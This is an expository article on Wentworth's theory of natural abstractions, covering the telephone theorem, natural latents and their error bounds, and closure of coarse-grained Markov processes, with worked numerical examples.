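Nearly all functions are close to a random table of outputs, so they are sensitive to even a few missing inputs. Wentworth proposes that good high-level summaries come from the rare functions that are not. Majority vote is a standard example. With a million random votes and fifty missing, the known votes settle the result about 96% of the time. The total energy of a gas is similar, because each atom contributes only a little and leaving out fifty hardly changes the total.

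The parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is completely unknown if a single bit is missing. If noise flips each of twenty bits with a probability of 10%, parity stays the same only 50.6% of the time. This is why Wentworth expects information that exists only in the relationship among many variables to disappear quickly in a noisy system.

The counting argument is suggestive, but physical laws aren't randomly chosen functions, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular quantity, such as the pressure in one corner of the box, is sensitive or insensitive. Wentworth says the theory would need a much fuller account of insensitive functions, including the many that fall between majority and parity.

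### A bit passed through a hundred stages

Engineers design digital circuits to resist noise, and a hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a circuit passes a single bit through a long row of stages as either 0 or 1 volt, and each stage adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts. A detector at the end reads anything above 0.5 volts as 1.

Without restoration, each stage passes on whatever voltage it receives, so the noise accumulates. After 100 stages its standard deviation is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ volt. The detector makes a mistake when the noise exceeds half a volt in the wrong direction, which happens about 31% of the time.

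With restoration, every stage compares its input with 0.5 volts and sends out a clean 0 or 1 before more noise is added. A mistake now requires noise of at least five standard deviations at a single stage, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10^-7. After 100 stages, the chance that the bit is wrong is about 0.003%.

| Stages | Error without restoration | Error with restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
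| 10 | 5.7% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 31% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 48% | 0.3% |
| 1.7 million | 49.8% | 31% |
| 10 million | 49.9% | 49.8% |

The restored bit also becomes less reliable, but much more slowly. If p is the chance of a mistake at each stage, the chance of a wrong bit after n stages is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - (1-2p)^n)$. After about 1.7 million stages, the restored circuit is as unreliable as the unrestored one was after 100. As n goes to infinity, both error rates approach 50%, so neither circuit transmits any information by the telephone theorem's standard.

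This conclusion is clearly wrong for engineering purposes. Halving the noise to 0.05 volts would make the restored bit last for about 7 × 10^22 stages, or roughly 20,000 years if each stage took ten picoseconds. The bit is a good summary because almost nothing is lost over that long stretch, which the infinite limit leaves out. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus of this kind in the mutual information, instead of looking only at its final value.

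### Measuring summaries in a simulated system

Before the telephone theorem, Wentworth tried to find these summaries by computer. *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) simulated a flat network of 50,000 variables in which only neighbours were connected. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables with arrows into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. Wentworth then picked two distant neighbourhoods, one with 109 variables and the other with 129, and asked how many numbers were needed to summarise all the information in one that was relevant to the other.

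In a Gaussian system, the answer is the number of non-zero singular values of the covariance matrix between the neighbourhoods. The steeply falling list in Wentworth's slides came from this comparison. Wentworth judged that at most seven of the values were really non-zero, and probably only three, since rounding errors could account for the others.

A comparison with a third neighbourhood again suggested a summary of about three numbers. Two of the three were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. When Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood step by step, the number of variables on its edge kept growing while the size of the summary stayed roughly constant, so the method was not merely finding the edge.

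The results depended on the layout of the network and the strength of its connections. When any variable could connect to any other, so that no two were ever far apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often failed to match. Noise wiped out everything when the connections were too weak, and one pattern dominated the network when they were too strong. Wentworth set the strength at the boundary between these two cases, reasoning that a system with compact summaries there should have them at any strength.

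This is good evidence that local connections and noise alone can produce compact summaries, but weaker evidence about exactly how compact they are. The size of a singular value depends on the units, so a tiny one may still carry useful information if the variables involved hardly vary. A commenter also pointed out that the network contained nothing like a thermostat. Living things and machines adjust many of their parts to keep others steady, and this could change which information travels.

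Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but gave this up within months. A linear approximation shows how fast nearby paths separate but not how they later mix. Over a small enough range, for example, the rule that multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole-number part is multiplication by ten, which is linear and loses no information. The loss comes from dropping the whole-number part, which brings widely separated values back together.

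Exact calculation was not feasible either. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Even writing down the answer can take too much space, because a table of the joint states of many patches of wood in a chair grows exponentially with the number of patches. The telephone theorem was appealing partly because it suggested searching for equations between neighbouring layers, which should be much easier. Wentworth later reported that attempts to compute summaries in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, had basically failed, but that a related method had worked quite well on an image-generating neural network.

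### What the theorem leaves open

One early reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological", which is mostly fair. Obviously, the full list of probabilities $P(M_0|M_n)$ keeps whatever information $M_n$ contains about $M_0$, and a quantity that can't fall below zero can't keep falling by the same amount. The theorem gives researchers something definite to search for, but it doesn't explain why what they find should be a recognisable quantity like temperature rather than a huge table of probabilities.

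The summary can also be large. If a chain of computers copies a one-terabyte file with perfect error correction, all eight trillion bits survive, so the summary is the entire file. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. When Chan, Lang and Jenner objected, Wentworth conceded that this had been an intuition from physics and was "arguably not true in general at all".

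The case for small summaries therefore rests on observation. In the 2021 slides, Wentworth presents people's ability to divide the world into chunks with low-dimensional summaries as an empirical finding, and adds that something like this must often be true for science to work. That seems right, because nobody could repeat a laboratory experiment if its result depended on millions of details about the rest of the world. But this argument supports the claim only for systems that scientists have managed to study.

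Extending the results to finite distances was harder than Wentworth had expected. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had run into the same problem with a related theorem about infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what the theorem implied about windows, and objected that there are only finitely many of them.

Wentworth described to Chan, Lang and Jenner one finite result that doesn't need a chain. Suppose n variables jointly give information about a target Y, such as a thousand thermometers in one room. If we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information, the total loss can't exceed the entropy H(Y), so at some point the next removal must lose at most H(Y)/n. At that step, any single remaining variable is almost dispensable. This is an improvement, but the step might come only after all the useful information has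 gone.

A more ambitious plan was to show that the summaries lead to a simple kind of probability distribution. An *exponential family* is a set of distributions of the form

$$P(x|\theta) = c(\theta)\,h(x)\,e^{\theta \cdot g(x)},$$

where θ is a list of parameters, g(x) is an equally long list of features of the data, h(x) is a fixed weighting, and c(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normal distribution has this form. So does the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, in which the feature is the energy and the parameter depends on the temperature. If every long-range summary had this form, a computer could store a few features instead of an enormous table.

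The classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem gave some reason for hope. Roughly, if a fixed-size summary is sufficient for any number of independent measurements, the measurements must come from an exponential family. Wentworth generalised this to variables that depend on one another through a sparse network. If such a summary exists for these variables, all but a relatively small number of the factors in their joint distribution must have the exponential form.

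Soares objected that the generalised theorem assumes the hardest part, which is that a small summary of the data exists. A distribution can have few parameters and still lack such a summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but keeping all the information that a set of measurements gives about it requires keeping the whole sorted list. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap that had gone unnoticed. A later proof meant to connect the theorem to long-range information was wrong, and by 2023 Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that the whole claim was false.

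The telephone theorem also doesn't match the definition it was meant to serve, because it follows a single original message through a single series of layers, while the definition requires one summary of X that works for every distant Y. A camera across the kitchen can record the toaster's colour, while a thermometer behind a screen registers only its warmth. Different information survives along each chain of layers, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the two to agree. The simulated neighbourhoods agreed on two numbers out of three, but that was a measurement on one network. Wentworth's later work on natural latents starts by looking for information that one can recover from many different parts of the system.

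## Testing whether a summary is a natural latent

Measuring any small patch of metal in a spinning gear gives nearly the same rotation speed, and anyone who knows that speed can predict the average motion of every patch. Wentworth considered a summary good if people could both learn it and use it in many places.

Wentworth first tried to define such information by a process called *resampling*, which discards the value of one variable in a set and draws a new value from its probability distribution given all the others, then repeats this with another variable, and so on. Resampling a patch changes its random rattling but preserves the gear's speed, because the other patches still determine it. Wentworth defined the redundant information as whatever survives indefinitely, and argued that distant variables are independent once it is known. One summary would then work for every chain of layers,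 which the telephone theorem does not guarantee.

In a finite system, however, almost no information survives resampling indefinitely. Suppose someone measures a stick N times, with an error of σ each time. Each round of resampling redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length. After T rounds, the average has moved by about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/N}$. With 1,000 measurements and an error of one millimetre, that is 0.14 millimetres after ten rounds but 45 millimetres after a million. The definition therefore needs infinitely many variables, and what survives depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

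When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents in 2023, they said that the inability to handle approximation had been a major gap. A natural latent's errors are measured in bits, and one can calculate them for two parts of a finite system.

### Two errors to measure

A *latent variable* (Λ), such as the unknown bias of a coin, is one that a model adds to explain how the observed variables are related. Testing a candidate involves choosing two or more parts of the system, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, working out the joint probability distribution of the parts and Λ, and then checking two conditions.

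The first, *mediation*, is that the parts are independent given Λ. Its error is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P\,||\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from P using a code designed for Q. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Here P is the real distribution and Q is the one in which Λ accounts for every connection between the parts:

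$$\epsilon_{med} = D_{KL}\Big(P(\Lambda, X_1, \dots, X_n)\,\Big|\Big|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i|\Lambda)\Big).$$

For two parts this equals $I(X_1;X_2|\Lambda)$, the information they still share after one learns Λ.

The second condition, *redundancy*, is that each part alone determines Λ. The error for part i is $H(\Lambda|X_i)$, the uncertainty about Λ that remains once $X_i$ is known. The largest of these errors is $\epsilon_{red}$. If both $\epsilon_{med}$ and $\epsilon_{red}$ are small, Λ is an approximate natural latent.

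Mediation fails when a summary leaves out something that the parts share, and redundancy fails when it includes something that only some of them show. *A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates this with a field of red tulips less than a metre tall and yellow sunflowers mostly over 1.5 metres. Across the whole field, colour helps predict height, but within one species it doesn't, so species mediates between the two. Either colour or height is enough to identify the species, so species is also redundant. A summary that gave both the species and the exact height would still mediate, but it would fail redundancy because colour doesn't reveal the exact height. If someone painted all the tulips yellow, colour would no longer reveal the species, and species would stop being a natural latent over colour and height.

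### A bit carried on two wires

Suppose two distant wires on a chip carry the same bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the same noise as in the restoring circuit, a detector misreads the bit with probability p = 2.9 × 10^-7, so the uncertainty left after one reading is

$$H(\Lambda|X_i) \le p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} \approx 0.000007 \text{ bits}.$$

Knowing the exact voltage can only reduce this. If the noise on one wire is independent of the noise on the other, the mediation error is zero, and the bit is very nearly an exact natural latent.

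A constant summary passes the redundancy test perfectly, but its mediation error is about 1 bit because it explains none of the information the wires share. A list of both exact voltages mediates perfectly but fails the redundancy test, because neither wire's voltage can be used to determine the noise on the other.

The test can also expose a connection that the designer overlooked. Suppose half of the noise variance on each wire comes from interference that reaches both. The detectors are as reliable as before, but one voltage now helps predict the other even when the bit is known, so the mediation error rises to 0.21 bits. A designer can ignore this error unless they want to predict exact voltages rather than just bits.

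The two parts can also be the same system at two times. For the restored bit, the uncertainty about the original is about 0.0005 bits after 100 stages. After 1.7 million stages it is 0.89 bits, and the bit is no longer a useful natural latent between the first and last stages. The test therefore shows how many stages the summary lasts, which the telephone theorem does not. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a Markov chain in which, over some number of steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last.

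### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main result in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper is that if one latent Λ mediates between a set of parts and another latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

The exact case has a short proof. Because Λ′ is redundant, either part determines it, so $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so once Λ is known, Λ′ has only one possible value.

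In the approximate case, the uncertainty in Λ′ is at most the sum of the errors:

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

For two parts, one can show this by splitting the uncertainty into what $X_1$ would reveal about Λ′ and what would remain afterwards:

$$H(\Lambda'|\Lambda) = I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) + H(\Lambda'|\Lambda, X_1).$$

The second term is at most $\epsilon_{red}$, because $X_1$ nearly determines Λ′ by itself. To limit the first term, replace Λ′ with the pair (Λ′, $X_2$), which can only increase the information:

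$$I(\Lambda';X_1|\Lambda) \le I(X_2;X_1|\Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1|X_2, \Lambda).$$

The first term on the right is $\epsilon_{med}$. The second term can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once $X_2$ is known, which is at most $\epsilon_{red}$.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. In the two-wire example, the exact voltage of the first wire is a mediator, and so is a record of every electron in both wires, and each contains the bit. A natural latent also determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they contain the same information, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

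### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias, Λ, mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side in the first batch, Λ′, is approximately redundant, because the same side is usually more common in the second.

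The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about who won the first. A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure, because the winner is in serious doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a 6% chance of happening and leaves close to 1 bit of uncertainty. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first winner, so anyone who knows the bias could guess that winner correctly at least 94% of the time.

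That general bound counts the redundancy error twice, although the first batch determines its own winner exactly. Counting the two errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is about three times too large here, but still small enough to be useful.

The winner is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each batch shows roughly how large the coin's bias is as well as its direction. The winner accounts for less than 1 of these bits, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits.

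### Translation between two agents

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them using different latents, each of which mediates between the observables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

One direction follows from what we have already proved. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

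For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$, which trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ can't add any information about it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

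The argument is correct, but it depends on Bob adopting the complete microstate of one chunk as a concept, which nobody who wanted to understand a gas would do. If Bob has limited memory and must use a short summary, a weaker condition might be enough for Alice. The proof shows only that naturality is necessary when Bob's choice has no further limits.

The guarantee also covers translation in only one direction. If Alice uses the logical bit and Bob tracks every electron, Alice's bit is a function of Bob's latent, but not vice versa. Both latents have to be natural for translation to work both ways.

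Wentworth and Lorell hope the theorem will help people and AI systems communicate, and help scientists who want their concepts to outlast their theories. A later theory may have quite different concepts from an earlier one. But if it makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and accounts for everything that connects them, its concepts determine any natural latent that the earlier theory used for those parts.

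The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but the agents must use the same two observables and agree exactly on the probabilities of those observables, though they may disagree about everything else. For example, if Alice describes two particles by their positions and Bob describes the same particles by their centre of mass and separation, the theorem doesn't apply.

### When no natural latent exists

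An exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts satisfy an equation, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, with probability 1 and are independent given the common value of the two sides. That common value is then a natural latent. The equation is a deterministic constraint of the kind that appears in the telephone theorem.

We can picture this as a table with a row for each value of $X_1$, a column for each value of $X_2$, and a probability in each cell. An exact natural latent exists when we can reorder the rows and columns so that all the non-zero cells lie in separate blocks, with no row or column passing through two of them. Within each block, knowing the row must give no information about the column. The latent is the label of the block. For instance, suppose each variable has ten values and the probability is spread evenly over two blocks of 25 cells. Learning one variable narrows the other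 from ten values to five, so they share 1 bit, and the label contains all of it. (If there is only one block, the latent is a constant and the parts share nothing.)

Most pairs of related variables don't fit this pattern. For example, suppose a repeater copies a random bit but flips it one time in ten. All four combinations of the two bits are possible, so a function of the first bit can always equal a function of the second only if both are constant. A constant summary leaves all the shared information unexplained, which gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits. A summary that copies the first bit mediates perfectly, but knowing the second bit still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the summary. No other function of the two bits has a smaller total error, so there is no good natural latent here, even though the bits are strongly related.

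Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that constants and copies are always available as latents, so the best latent for two variables is never worse than the best of these. It can be much better, as in a commenter's example of two random strings whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. For 2,000-bit strings, a constant or a copy has an error of 1,000 bits, but the shared first half is an exact natural latent.

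### Temperature over separate chunks of gas

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, compared across well-separated chunks of the gas. They present it informally, but the errors are easy to estimate, and temperature behaves differently from a logical bit.

Suppose a box of helium is equally likely to have any temperature from 290 to 310 kelvin. A cube of the gas one micrometre across gives the temperature to within about 0.05 kelvin. The exact temperature mediates between two such cubes. But it badly fails the redundancy test, because it has infinitely many digits and either cube alone can be used to find only the first few.

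Coarsely rounding the temperature makes the summary easier to recover from each cube, but both cubes still contain some information about the dropped digits. This shared information produces a mediation error.

| Temperature rounded to the nearest | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kelvin | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 kelvin | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 kelvin | 1.25 | 0.05 |

No choice of rounding makes both errors very small, even with larger cubes. Cubes a millimetre across give the temperature to within about two millionths of a kelvin, which allows much finer rounding, but the trade-off between the errors is the same.

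The summary captures more information as the cubes get larger. The smaller cubes share about 6 bits about the temperature and the larger ones about 21, but in both cases the best rounding leaves out roughly half a bit. Temperature is therefore a very good natural latent relative to how much information the chunks share, but its errors in bits do not approach zero. A logical bit can do better because it has no values between 0 and 1, so there are no borderline cases for a little noise to blur.

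Whether a quantity passes the test depends on which parts one compares. If an insulating piston slides freely between two chambers of gas, the pressures become equal but the temperatures may stay different. Pressure is then approximately a natural latent between the chambers. Two chunks of gas within the same chamber also share a temperature.

### Many small parts

The theorem gives poor bounds when there are many parts, partly because the latent has to be recoverable from each part alone. In the example of the drawer of biased coins, a single toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which sort of coin it is, a batch of three leaves 0.14, and a batch of nine leaves 0.005. So the sort of coin is a poor natural latent over eighteen separate tosses but a very good one over two batches of nine.

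Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same approach for 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. Their error bound grows with the number of observables, so they compare the first 500 rolls with the last 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part.

Small mediation errors also add up. Suppose a thousand wires carry the same bit, and 1% of the noise variance on each comes from a shared source. The mediation error is about 0.00007 bits for any two wires, but about 5.5 bits for all thousand together. Dividing the wires into two groups of 500 reduces the error to about 0.9 bits. This is still far more than the error for a single pair, because averaging 500 voltages makes the shared noise much easier to detect. Grouping therefore can't fix a summary that leaves out a real common influence. The modeller should probably add the shared noise to the summary, since either group of wires gives a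 fair estimate of it.

Another option is to relax the condition to *weak redundancy*, which requires that one can recover the latent after dropping any single part, instead of from each part alone as strong redundancy requires. Any 999 rolls of the die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, so the bias comes close to meeting this condition. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* (2024) notes that strong redundancy over two or three parts, rather than all of them, is enough to show that two agents' latents match.

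A single latent can't represent information well when it belongs to only some of the parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) shows that the theorem about two natural latents determining each other is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. An approximate condensation yields a weak natural latent for any chosen subset.

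### Latents that contain extra randomness

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser redundancy condition for two parts. It required only that once one part is known, the other gives almost no further information about Λ:

$$I(\Lambda;X_1|X_2) \approx 0, \qquad I(\Lambda;X_2|X_1) \approx 0.$$

A latent that meets both this condition and mediation is a *stochastic* natural latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) introduced a stricter kind, the *deterministic* natural latent, in which each part nearly determines Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic, because a part can't give more information about Λ than the uncertainty that remains about it.

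A summary can meet the looser condition without meeting the stricter one. For example, it could contain the bit on the two wires and the result of an unrelated coin toss. Neither wire carries any information about the toss, so the looser condition still holds. But the toss adds 1 bit to the uncertainty that remains about the summary after examining one wire. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that relying on stochastic latents had forced them to attach an ugly and confusing caveat to everything in an earlier paper.

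A reader of their work suggested a more familiar example. Depending on the temperature, a mirror may be foggy and a person may have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, the mirror and the skin contain the same information about it, and the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but each reveals whether it is above or below the point where they change, and that is a deterministic natural latent.

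Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable error. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof was supposed to show that the error increases by a factor of at most nine, but Harwood and Gillen found that one step could increase it without limit. They still believed the conjecture. In a long numerical search over small distributions, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

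Lorell (2026) proved the conjecture in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using AI models to produce the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. For any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Other researchers soon reduced this factor to 698 and then to 96. One of them also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

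The size of the factor matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 1.8 bits, which may be no better than using a constant as the latent. A factor of 96 lowers this bound to about 0.1 bits. The smallest possible factor is at least 1.948 and may be close to 2. Lorell hopes that a proof with a smaller factor will also be easier to understand, since the existing one gives little insight into why the result is true.

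The theorem limits the sum of the errors. It can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and only a bounded increase in redundancy error. In the example of the random bit and its unreliable copy, a stochastic latent could reveal the first bit 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Compared with a constant, this latent has 1% less mediation error and about 0.005 bits more redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random. To reduce the mediation error at all, it has to distinguish between some of the four combinations every time, which adds at least 0.47 bits of redundancy error, about 100 times as much. Revealing the bit even less often can make this ratio as large as one likes.

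### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice knows that a function from Bob's latent to hers exists, but this may not help her calculate it. If Bob stored the bit in encrypted form, for example, his latent would still determine hers, but without the key she might have no practical way to read it. Even when the function is simple, Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

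The tests also can't distinguish between two representations of the same information. A temperature in kelvin and a scrambled code for that temperature will both pass or both fail, although only the first is convenient for calculation. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth lists the choice of representation as an open problem. Another open problem is how to find the laws that relate high-level variables. Natural latents may show that temperature, pressure and density belong in a description of a gas, but they don't provide the gas law that relates them.

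## Testing whether the coarse variables predict their own future

A summary can be a natural latent without predicting what will happen next, but people who make forecasts or run simulations need one that does. For them, a coarse description is adequate if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microstate would, a property called *closure*. A logic designer relies on closure when calculating the next bits from the present ones without looking at voltages. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, calls a level of description well defined if it has closure.

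### Merging two states out of three

Suppose a system has three microstates, a1, a2 and b, and jumps between them at each tick of a clock with these probabilities:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Merging a1 and a2 gives a single state, A. The chance of moving to b is 10% from either a1 or a2, so someone who knows only that the system is in A can predict the next merged state as well as someone who knows the microstate. The merged chain has two states, and it stays in A with probability 0.9 and in b with probability 0.6. In the long run it spends 80% of its time in A, the same share that the full chain spends in a1 and a2 combined.

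A Markov chain that passes this check is *strongly lumpable*. For any two microstates x and x′ in the same group, and for every group B, the total probability of moving into B has to be the same:

$$\sum_{y \in B} P(y|x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y|x').$$

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains Kemeny and Snell's theorem that this condition holds exactly when the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution over the microstates.

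Changing one row of the transition matrix is enough to break this property. Suppose a2 now leads to a1, a2 and b with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The chance of moving to b is still 10% from a1 but is now 40% from a2. Someone who sees only that the system is in A can give only an average of the two, which is 24% in the long run.

That observer can do slightly better by counting the ticks since the system entered A. The chance of moving to b is 25% just after entry, 24% one tick later and 23.7% the tick after that, and it keeps falling towards 23.5%. It falls because the system leaves A less often from a1, so a long stay in A is evidence for a1. Discarding detail has made the best theory of the system more complicated. The observer needs a new forecast after every additional tick, without end, while someone who sees the microstate needs only three, which are 10%, 40% and 60%.

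The microstate provides about 0.057 bits of information about the next merged state beyond what the merged history provides. This is small compared with the observer's 0.86 bits of uncertainty at each tick, but it is an average. Whenever the system is in a2, the 24% forecast is wrong by 16 percentage points.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

In *Software in the natural world* (2024), Rosas, Geiger and colleagues examine when a natural system can be said to run software, meaning that a coarse level follows its own rules whatever the details underneath. They define three kinds of closure for a microscopic process X and a coarse process Z computed from X.

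*Informational closure* means that the microscopic past adds nothing to the coarse past for predicting the coarse future:

$$I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}|Z_{\text{past}}) = 0,$$

however far ahead one looks. The original three-state chain satisfies this exactly, and the altered one misses by 0.057 bits for the next tick.

*Causal closure* groups histories of X into classes that give the same forecast for the future of Z, then groups histories of Z by the same rule. The first set of classes captures every microscopic difference that affects this forecast. Z is causally closed if the two sets match one to one. In the original chain, each set has two classes, one for A and one for b. In the altered chain, the histories of X fall into three classes and the histories of Z into infinitely many.

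Rosas and colleagues proved that these two kinds of closure are equivalent. If the classes match, they give equally good forecasts. Conversely, suppose the coarse history predicts as well as the microscopic one. The classes of microscopic histories are the coarsest summary that gives the best possible forecast, so any summary that forecasts equally well, including the classes of coarse histories, must determine them. The classes of coarse histories can't contain any further distinctions, because they too are as coarse as the best forecast allows, so the two sets match.

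*Computational closure* uses a third set of classes, which groups histories of X that lead to the same forecast for X itself. Z is computationally closed if merging these classes produces Z's classes. A scientist could then find a theory of Z by simplifying the theory of X instead of starting again. When Z depends only on the current microstate, informational closure guarantees computational closure.

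The reverse isn't true, as a four-state system shows. From states 1 and 3 the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. An observer sees the letter A for states 1 and 2, and B for states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the letters behave like fair coin tosses, so past letters don't help predict the next one. All the coarse histories therefore fall into one class, and since one can always get a single class by merging others, Z is computationally closed. But the current microstate determines the next letter with certainty, so the coarse description misses one bit of information about the next letter at each step.

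The letters in this example also form a Markov chain, but only for suitable starting distributions, which makes the system *weakly* lumpable. So checking that a coarse process has no memory isn't enough. Past spins of a roulette wheel, for example, don't help predict the next one, even though the exact motion of the ball and wheel determines the result.

A coarse process can also be closed without being lumpable. If a system cycles through four states in a fixed order and an observer sees them as A, A, B, B, the observer needs the last two letters, not just the current one, to determine the next. Rosas and colleagues proved that closure and strong lumpability are equivalent when the coarse process is a Markov chain, given some standard conditions on the microscopic chain. They also warn that "causal" is accurate only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise, the classes are just the best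 predictors available.

### Closed descriptions that are useless

Closure alone doesn't make a description useful. A description that assigns the same label to every microstate is perfectly closed, because the label never changes and so it always predicts its own future correctly. Pure noise is also closed. If one part of a system is set by a new coin toss at every time step, neither its own past nor the microstate helps to predict it.

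Rosas and colleagues deal with this by counting classes of histories. A constant and a series of coin tosses each have only one class, so they count as computationally trivial. Two exact copies of a process have matching classes, so they count as one level instead of two.

This removes the emptiest descriptions but leaves some strange ones. One of their examples is a ring of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each old cell contributes to three new ones, and three is odd, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. This parity is perfectly closed and, if every starting pattern is equally likely, contains one bit of information. But it can't be determined if even one cell is hidden, so it would be a very poor natural latent.

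The original three-state chain shows a similar conflict over time. Here the two parts of the system are the microstates at two successive ticks, and the latent is the merged state at the first tick. An observer initially has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about this latent. Seeing the full microstate at the second tick reduces that only to 0.57 bits, so redundancy fails badly. Mediation also fails, by about 0.11 bits, because a system in a1 is more likely than one in a2 to be in a1 at the next tick. Neither failure affects closure, which requires only that the present merged state predict the next one.

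A good natural latent can also fail to be closed. Suppose a circuit runs the four-state example and sends its current letter down two distant wires. The letter is almost exactly a natural latent between the wires, as any bit they shared would be. But someone who has recorded every past letter can only guess the next one, even though the circuit's microstate already determines it.

### Why hydrodynamic equations close

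The density, momentum and energy of each small region of a fluid are its *hydrodynamic variables*. A physicist can use the current values of these variables to calculate how they will change, without tracking any molecules.

This works because collisions conserve these quantities while scrambling almost everything else. The energy in a small region of helium can change only if some of it crosses the region's edges, which takes time. A warm patch a millimetre across lasts for roughly a millisecond, during which each atom collides millions of times, so the flow of heat soon depends only on the temperatures nearby. If the gas is otherwise still, the temperature T approximately follows

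$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = D\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2},$$

where D measures how easily heat spreads and no microscopic variable appears.

For example, suppose we divide the gas into slices, and at each tick a slice's temperature moves toward each neighbour's by a tenth of the difference between them. A slice at 300 kelvin between slices at 310 and 302 kelvin warms by 1 + 0.2 kelvin, to 301.2. We can predict this from the whole row of temperatures, but not from the slice's own temperature alone. A set of variables can therefore be closed even when a single variable in it is not.

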